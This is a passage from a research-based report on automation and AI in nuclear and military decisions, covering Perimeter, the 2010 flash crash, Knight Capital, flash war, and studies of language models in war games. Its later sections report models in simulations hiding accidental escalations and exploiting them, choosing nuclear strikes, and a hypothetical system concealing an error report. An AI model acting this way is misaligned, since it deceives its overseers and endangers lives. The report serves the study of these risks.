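Suppose Soviet leaders had switched on the automatic mode during a crisis. A warhead then explodes by accident at a base near Moscow and cuts the lines to the leadership. The sensors correctly detect a nuclear explosion, and the equipment correctly registers that nobody answers. The command rockets launch and a world war begins, even though the system has no bug and received no false data. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably taking it for an accident. An officer at the reserve post might reason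 the same way, much as Petrov did about five missiles.

An unwise launch by Perimeter would not be misalignment either, because the machine would be doing what its makers wanted. Their mistake would be fixing the response before they knew the circumstances. People who think the humans in charge are the larger risk can therefore cite Perimeter as evidence. Testing would not have helped much, because a test can show that a machine launches when its conditions are met, but not that a launch would then be wise.

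The rejection of the automatic mode is also evidence that governments may keep people in control, since Soviet planners had a strong military reason to remove them from the last step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay on nuclear risk, suggests that leaders might usually do the same because they dislike limiting their own options and want to control any use of nuclear weapons. But a government that doubts its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate might accept dangerous automation because the alternative looks worse.

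### Using automation to threaten

Perimeter was built for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether a similar machine could help an aggressor.

Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft at the Russian forces there. In the first version, he didn't mention nuclear weapons, although participants were reminded that Russia had them. In the version they read next, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did either. This threat took two forms: either Putin controlled the launch, or an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's warning system detected the missiles or aircraft. Both forms added that British and American intelligence had confirmed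 Putin's order.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, each of whom saw only one form of the nuclear threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include a way to stop it. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov showed 117 members of parliament (MPs) both forms in random order, using the second wording.

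The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled:

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 percent) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher (20 against 10.9 percent "strongly opposed") | No significant difference | Higher (support about 9 points lower) |
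| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 percent) |

Automation strengthened the threat in every experiment, but in different ways. The strangest result came from the MPs, who thought an automated threat no more likely to end in nuclear use but were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have seen an automated threat as a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation. The 9-point gap in willingness to give in also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs.

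Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the vague warning. Automation added 0.18 points. Among the public in 2023, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

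In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the research more simply, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The 2025 paper supports both claims for the public in 2023, but only the second for MPs.

The experiments are better evidence of first reactions than of behaviour in a crisis. The text told participants that the machine was on, but in a real crisis Britain might suspect a bluff, and Russia would have difficulty proving otherwise. MPs also answered without intelligence briefings, pressure from allies or any consequences, and most would not be present when a prime minister decided. A real government might also look for a way to disable the machine, an option the survey did not offer.

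Still, a leader could be tempted by automation without proof that it works, just by believing it might frighten NATO. An automated threat also lets an enemy control the outcome only if the machine correctly identifies what the enemy does. The false alarms of the Cold War suggest how dangerous an error could be if a warning system could launch weapons by itself.

### What governments have promised

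At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise of human control: the United States, Britain, France and China. The promises and rules differ in how much they cover.

- **The American review of 2022.** The Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, promises "a human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this to at least some warning and advice. It does not extend to conventional forces.
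- **The joint paper of 2022.** Britain, France and the United States used nearly the same words in a paper for the United Nations. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that it never mentions AI.
- **The US–China statement of November 2024.** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover the information behind that decision. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting.
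- **The Political Declaration on military AI.** Sixty countries have endorsed this American-led statement on responsible use. Shanahan notes that a draft contained a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text does not mention them.
- **American law.** In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's launch decision. This is a statement of policy, and it does not set rules for AI in intelligence or conventional planning.
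- **Directive 3000.09.** The Pentagon's 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It reaches conventional weapons, which the nuclear promises do not. But it leaves "appropriate" open, and it has the gap on decision-support systems that Rosen and Anderson-Samways found.

These promises are recent. Chris McGuire, a former American official who also spoke to ChinaTalk, suggested a ban on AI in nuclear decisions while at the White House in 2021. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks the sentence got into the 2022 review partly because the officials had more important things to worry about.

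None of the promises includes a way to verify it. Vaddi observes that governments keep their military use of AI secret, so neither China nor the United States can see whether the other is keeping its word. An automated threat like the one in the survey would be easier to detect, because it works only if the country making it announces it publicly. But a government that wanted automated retaliation for its own reassurance could set it up secretly while claiming to keep its promise.

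### The inputs to a human decision

Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks a ban on automatic launch is the easy part. Even a president with sole authority to order a launch depends on other people and machines for information. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many conventional sensors, intelligence programs and networks also feed information into launch decisions. AI could be added to any of these without breaking a promise of human control over the launch order, and the president might not know.

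Several small errors could also combine. Suppose one program misclassifies a Russian exercise as preparations for war. Because of that assessment, a second program gives more weight to an ambiguous satellite image, and a language model then summarises both for the president's advisers. The advisers see what look like three independent signs of attack, although two of them depend on the first mistake. In June 1980 officers rejected the false data because separate sources disagreed, but here the sources would agree because they share the same mistake.

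The Soviet Union had a version of this problem before modern AI. A computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how officials fed it selected data that supported their fear of American aggression. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise, even though people kept full control of the weapons.

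Ryabikhin writes that the designers of Soviet warning satellites first planned to have an operator help assess what the satellites detected, but later dropped this role. They argued that experts had written the decision program, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. The warning level now changes automatically, though an operator can argue that the alarm is false. Russia could therefore leave the launch decision to a human while a program made most of the assessment on which that decision was based.

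Promises of human control over nuclear weapons also leave a gap because they don't cover conventional forces. Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft or other air and space weapons against it. An AI system planning a conventional air campaign could order such a launch without having any control over nuclear weapons. It could also target a Russian warning radar for sound military reasons. According to the 2001 chapter, Russian doctrine treated attacks on the warning system as possible grounds for a nuclear first strike.

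The main reply is that AI could be most useful in these same inputs. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in nuclear command" "profoundly wrong" because AI can improve early warning and detection. He thinks the line should be drawn at the decision to launch. Work on the surrounding systems has continued, and in 2026 Scharre and Depp mentioned AI for the cybersecurity of American nuclear command. A ban on all AI inputs would probably also rule out programs that catch false alarms.

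The American wording covers more than the US–China statement because it also requires a human in the loop for actions that are critical to informing the president. But it doesn't specify what that human must do, so an officer who passes on an AI summary without checking it is in the loop in the same sense as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Both sides are partly right, because the same tool can catch one false alarm and create another. Shanahan does not want to ban AI from these systems either. He asks governments to trace where it affects nuclear decisions, test how errors spread, and disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would have helped in the example of the three signs of attack, because an adviser who knew one program had used another's output could have asked for the original satellite image.

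Disclosure would not help with AI that finds an enemy's nuclear forces. Programs that track submarines or mobile launchers might belong entirely to a conventional navy or an intelligence agency, so promises about launch decisions would not cover them. If the programs worked, the other side could no longer count on its missiles surviving a first strike, and its generals would have a new reason to ask for an automatic retaliation system like Dead Hand.

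## Trading crashes and the fear of a flash war

Soviet planners rejected automatic nuclear retaliation partly because they feared they could not stop a countdown once it had begun. Trading firms have had a milder version of that problem with programs that buy and sell within milliseconds. In 2010 and 2012, some of these programs did great damage before anyone could stop them. American regulators reconstructed both failures in detail.

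### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The price of an E-mini follows an index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes the program that did the selling. It aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

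The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency trading programs, which may hold a contract for only seconds before selling it. As prices fell, these programs passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that such a sale would normally have taken several hours.

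CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, described the worst moment in an account published by the SEC. At about 2:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in half a second. The last 6 points took five thousandths of a second, as standing orders to sell at a certain price took effect. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

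Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms' programs had shut down automatically in response to abnormal prices, and people had to decide whether to restart them. The shutdowns protected each firm but together left so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from those before the crash.

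The cause is still in dispute. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and he pleaded guilty the following year. A CFTC official held him partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers that day. Scharre calls this kind of manipulation "behavioral hacking" because it exploits how predictably other people's programs react. An enemy could exploit predictable reactions in automated weapons in the same way.

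### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The 2010 crash depended on programs from rival firms reacting to each other. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed American shares, lost control of its own software without any such interaction.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had split customers' orders into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg.

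In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. Regulators had approved the programme only on 3 July. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept trading for orders that were already complete.

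Senior staff at Knight saw an unusually large position building up when the market opened. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

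The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. The software had made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

An earlier failure at Knight resembled NORAD's false alarm of 1979. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, it noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in. Such a check needs no AI and could have caught the fault almost at once.

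### Scharre's flash war

Scharre fears a military version of these crashes, a "flash war" in which the automated systems of opposing forces react to each other and escalate the fighting before leaders understand what is happening.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that countries are not in an AI arms race in the usual sense, because they spend too little on military AI. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at 0.7 percent of its 2020 budget. But he thinks they could enter an "arms race in speed". If one side's weapons react faster, the other may have to automate its own to keep up, even if the machines make worse decisions than people. Both sides may end up with less control and no advantage.

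Rivals also keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its own systems will behave against the other's. A fight between these systems could produce behaviour that neither side's engineers had seen. By the time a government learned of one exchange of fire, several more might have taken place. Its order to stop would arrive late and bind only its own forces.

Such a war might begin with a drone patrol during a crisis. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that officers can give people ambiguous instructions, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. A drone needs more exact instructions. Its makers might program it to attack any radar that appears to be guiding a missile towards it. If it destroys such a radar, the other side's air defences might automatically shoot down every drone nearby. The first side's software could then classify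 that as an attack and strike the launchers, which would put the two governments at war even though every machine had followed its instructions.

The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* extends the idea to "robot generals" that command all of a country's forces. In its scenario, an American system bombs bases and command posts in China, China strikes back, and the system retaliates with nuclear weapons. The nuclear step would require a machine with authority to launch them, which current American policy does not allow. The earlier steps need only conventional weapons, and they could leave a president with minutes to decide how to respond to a war already under way.

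Scharre thinks it may take several decades before machines fight at this speed along an entire front. He also sees pressure against this, because armed forces want to control their own weapons and American officers are sceptical of machines that sometimes make mistakes. A smaller clash could come much sooner, as warships have had automatic missile defences since the 1980s.

### Measuring the damage before correction

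Scharre's 2016 paper offers a way to compare such dangers. A system's "damage potential" is the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead, targets, rate of attack, ammunition, and range, and on how long people take to stop it.

He compares weapons that could all use the same faulty program for recognising enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can attack only once because it destroys itself in the attack. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles might search for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it had no missiles left. If the drone had to ask a person before each shot, the person could stop it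 after the first mistake.

That is Scharre's main reason for keeping people involved. They make mistakes too, and they did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns, but he thinks they kept a few errors from becoming many.

Damage potential also has to include every weapon that could fail at the same time from the same flaw, which is called a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. He thinks common-mode failures are far less likely among soldiers, because people differ.

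A simplified calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose an army has 200 armed drones along a disputed border, and an update causes them to mistake the neighbour's air-traffic radars for missile radars. Each drone carries four missiles and can fire one every two minutes, or half a missile a minute. Operators need six minutes to notice the attacks, work out that they are a mistake and send an order to stop. If every drone has targets in range, the number of missiles fired is:

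0.5 missiles a minute × 200 drones × 6 minutes = 600 missiles

Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Situation | Calculation | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 × 200 × 6 | 600 |
| Operators need only one minute | 0.5 × 200 × 1 | 100 |
| Only ten drones have the update | 0.5 × 10 × 6 | 30 |
| Operators need 30 minutes | 0.5 × 200 × 30 = 3,000 | 800, because the drones run out |

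The army can halve the number of missiles fired by halving the drones' rate of fire, the number of drones running the same program, or the time operators take to stop them, as long as the drones do not run out of missiles first. They are empty after eight minutes, and an order to stop is then useless. Knight's attempted repair did the opposite of the second measure by spreading the fault from one server to eight. If one AI model directed the whole force, a fault could affect far more than drones.

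The calculation leaves out the chance that the fault occurs. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. A government would still have to weigh many small mistakes by people against a rare mistake by 200 drones at once, and the rare mistake is more likely to start a war.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

The five-second pause worked in 2010 because every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once. War has no such authority, a point the Foreign Policy (2018) version of Scharre's argument makes about circuit breakers, the automatic halts that take a share out of trading when its price moves too fast. Even in markets, circuit breakers interrupt sudden price swings but don't prevent them. Exchanges triggered more than 1,000 circuit breakers on one day in August 2015.

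An American commission on AI and national security has called for "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop automated systems from escalating a conflict. Two rivals could agree to install them, but neither could easily check the other's software. One side could still limit its own weapons without an agreement. If each drone in the example needed new permission after its first missile, the error would end at 200 missiles instead of 600. But the same limit would apply during a real attack, so a commander might remove it in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

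Markets can also undo some of the harm by cancelling trades, though Knight still had to bear its loss. Share prices recovered quickly in 2010 because the companies were worth about as much as before, whereas a country that has lost its radars and their crews has a real reason to fight.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. A trading program can keep sending orders, but a drone runs out of missiles and has to go back for more. Ships take hours or days to reach a battle, and armies may take weeks. Automation speeds up decisions much more than movement. In a US Army test in Arizona in 2020, described by The Nation, computers took data from sensors and sent firing instructions to artillery, reportedly all within 20 seconds, but the guns still had to be in range. Such physical delays protect a country best at the start of a campaign, before opposing forces are close together.

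Leaders can also refuse to escalate. The trading programs in 2010 reacted to each other because their owners had set them to do so. If one government keeps people in charge of retaliation, the exchange can end with the first salvo, much as Iran chose not to go to war over the downing of its airliner in 1988. But those people would have to believe that the attack was an accident. Scharre points out that Soviet officers could have used the hotline to ask Washington about the false alarm of 1983. They would have learned little from an American denial, because an attacker would also deny it.

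It is therefore easier to imagine a few minutes of automated fighting between forces already close together, followed by hours in which leaders decide how to respond to the deaths, than a whole war that begins and ends in seconds. The calculation above describes the fighting, but the leaders' response depends on politics and on how much the two sides trust each other.

### Speed without advanced AI

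Neither crash required advanced AI. The selling program in 2010 followed a simple rule about trading volume, and Knight's losses came from abandoned code with a missing counter. An army could fail in the same way if it used ordinary programs that fired quickly and shared a fault. The sceptics are right that speed alone does not separate AI from older software.

Advanced AI could still bring that speed to more of a war. Simple rules can direct a missile defence but not a campaign, so armies have needed people, who are slower, for most of the work. An AI system that could plan attacks, move units and respond to the enemy would remove much of the delay.

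It could also make mistakes harder to foresee. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling television static as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

But AI could also help correct errors sooner. A current language model could have read Knight's 97 emails before the market opened and warned the staff. The exchange's pause in 2010 shows that an automatic safeguard can act when people are too slow, as long as the same fault does not disable it.

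Power Peg, like the Patriot, had no goals of its own, and Knight's systems openly reported the error. In the drone example, a misaligned system could use up every missile by hiding such a report for two more minutes.

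## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Knight Capital's faulty program could only buy and sell. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read an account of a crisis, compare several responses and defend its choice fluently. This makes it a more plausible adviser to a general than earlier software, but also harder to check. Since 2024, researchers have put such models in charge of simulated countries and recorded their decisions.

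These researchers do not propose letting a model decide whether to wage nuclear war. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep that decision. But models may still supply the assessments and options that people use to make it.

### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game with five models, and all five escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to build up their armed forces, and in some runs the escalation score rose by more than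 half in a single day.

Models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely launched nuclear attacks. In the game that began peacefully, nuclear attacks made up 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7 percent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, with similar teams simulated by three OpenAI models. The teams responded to a crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and describing the players to the model as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths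 made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it could not show whether experts would handle nuclear weapons more carefully than the models.

### The rules of Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three newer models against one another in a tournament. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

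The two countries in the game loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better nuclear forces and the other has a larger army. Every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an action. The two did not have to match.
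4. The game revealed both actions at once, so neither side could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words, and Payne gave each action a number the models could not see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and an attack on them was 1,000. Eight options, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, had negative numbers. The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game immediately.

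Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the change was accidental.

### Threats, strikes and deadlines

Every game included nuclear signalling by at least one side. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level:

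| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Nuclear use (450+) | Threat to cities (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95 percent of games and the level of threats to cities in 76 percent. The first figure may be too high, because every option above 450 counts as use, including two that only threaten an attack on cities. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures for the same tournament, about 75 percent for nuclear use and about half for threats to cities. Counting threats as use might explain the difference in the first figure but not in the second.

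All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn, after being told in the game's instructions that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude treated the same warning in another game as possibly false, much as Petrov had treated his computer's warning in 1983, and wrote that acting on flawed intelligence "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice.

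Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than anything else did. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models, and the median of its highest action per game was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and the median was 900. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

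In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, often threatening stronger action than it took. On turn 19 of 20, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional offensive.

The effect of deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios because, as Payne acknowledges, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and several of these were desperate. One described a defeat that would destroy the country's political system and included the line "all options must be considered". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mining rights, where its country's survival was not at stake. On the last turn of one, when it was behind, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic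 defeat". Two games are weak evidence, and running each scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

### Accidents and concessions

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs presents them as cases in which the models went further than their own reasoning supported, but the game itself escalated the models' actions.

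When an accident made a model's action go further than it had chosen, the game notified the model and prompted it to consider telling the other side. No model did so in any of the 46 turns with accidents. Some tried to take advantage of the accident instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had given it a "madman" window, because the opponent might now believe it would escalate unpredictably. Opponents who suffered from an accident took it as a sign of aggression or dishonesty, and had no way to know it was unintended. An explanation might not have convinced them, but it would have had little downside.

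In about 650 choices, the models never selected any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing badly. The most conciliatory action they took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. The side with the higher number gained territory, so a concession usually lost ground and earned nothing in return. A player who cared only about winning would never make one. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, which would have counted as a defeat in a game that gave no credit for avoiding a war.

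Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After an action at 450 or above, the other side reduced its level only 14 or 18 percent of the time (Payne gives both figures). The outcome also depended heavily on which models were playing. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, while GPT-5.2's game against itself went 40 turns without anything beyond nuclear signalling.

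### Asking the same question five times

Payne's games follow a few crises in depth. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, instead asked many separate questions. Rivera and colleagues list Scale AI among the firms building military decision systems with language models for the American government. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

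Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied the country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

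In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In a version where China had attacked the United States, Gemini recommended threatening nuclear force. Its stated reasons were that a nuclear strike would be disproportionate and that a milder response might not show how serious the attack was.

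The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their escalation answers. Both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. All eight models chose a nuclear option less often than random choice would have, which was 40 percent of the time.

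Averaged across the models, the nuclear rate was 31 percent when the country being advised was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because their real nuclear policies differ.

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

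Agreement in all five runs is a demanding standard. A model that gives the same answer four times out of five will do so five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the same arithmetic shows how testers can miss a bad answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five:

- A tester who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing it.
- A tester who asks five times still has a 33 percent chance of missing it.
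- A headquarters that asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of receiving the recommendation at least once.

The rarer an answer is, the more runs a tester needs to find it. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 2 percent of runs of a prompt, the tester needs about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

Models are inconsistent in free-form answers as well as multiple-choice ones. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five earlier models that answered in their own words, and found that their advice differed in substance, not only in phrasing. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

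### Why the rates cannot be compared

Payne's 95 percent and the benchmark's 8 to 23 percent may look like conflicting answers to one question, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Payne's tournament | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Games in which either side ever reached a level | Single answers |
| Situation | A crisis that develops against an opponent | Separate questions |
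| Model's task | Win a contest over territory | Recommend a course of action |
| Countries | Invented | Real |
| Options | 30, including eight concessions | Five, including one without escalation |

The first difference matters most because a fairly low rate per choice can become a very high rate per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching the level of nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would reach it (1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96). This calculation is only an illustration, since real choices in a game affect one another.

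The rate per choice does appear to have been low in Payne's data. He counts 28 choices at 450 or above after which the game continued, about 4 percent of all choices. This count excludes strikes on the final turn. Even this rate is not equivalent to the benchmark's, because a model in the seventh turn of a losing war faces a different decision from a model answering a new question.

The studies also reach different conclusions about the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Payne thinks the taboo did little to restrain his models, while Jensen and colleagues think their results are consistent with it. Both may be right about their own setting, since a model could avoid nuclear use when asked for advice but choose it after many turns of a contest it is losing. Researchers would have to put the same model through the same crisis in both formats to find out.

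### Making models more cautious

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can make the models more cautious. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two kinds of change.

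One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Some of these additions gave advice about escalation, while others told the model to write out its thoughts about risk before it acted. Each version ran ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
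| Advice about escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also reduced nuclear actions to zero. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but their final scores were about 40 percent lower than without the instruction.

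These effects are large for such small changes, although they come from one model in one scenario. The main weakness is that the score measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game because its restraint was predictable and its rivals could escalate safely. A government at war might therefore remove the cautious instruction when it was most needed.

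Lowering a model's temperature makes it give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is a good one.

Instructions can also make a model more aggressive. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, a prompt that encouraged coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 percent. A reminder of basic legal norms brought it back to 10.9 percent. The language a model reasons in can matter too. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Anyone who can edit the instructions, whether an official, a contractor or an intruder, can therefore change how aggressive the advice is.

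### Objections to the experiments

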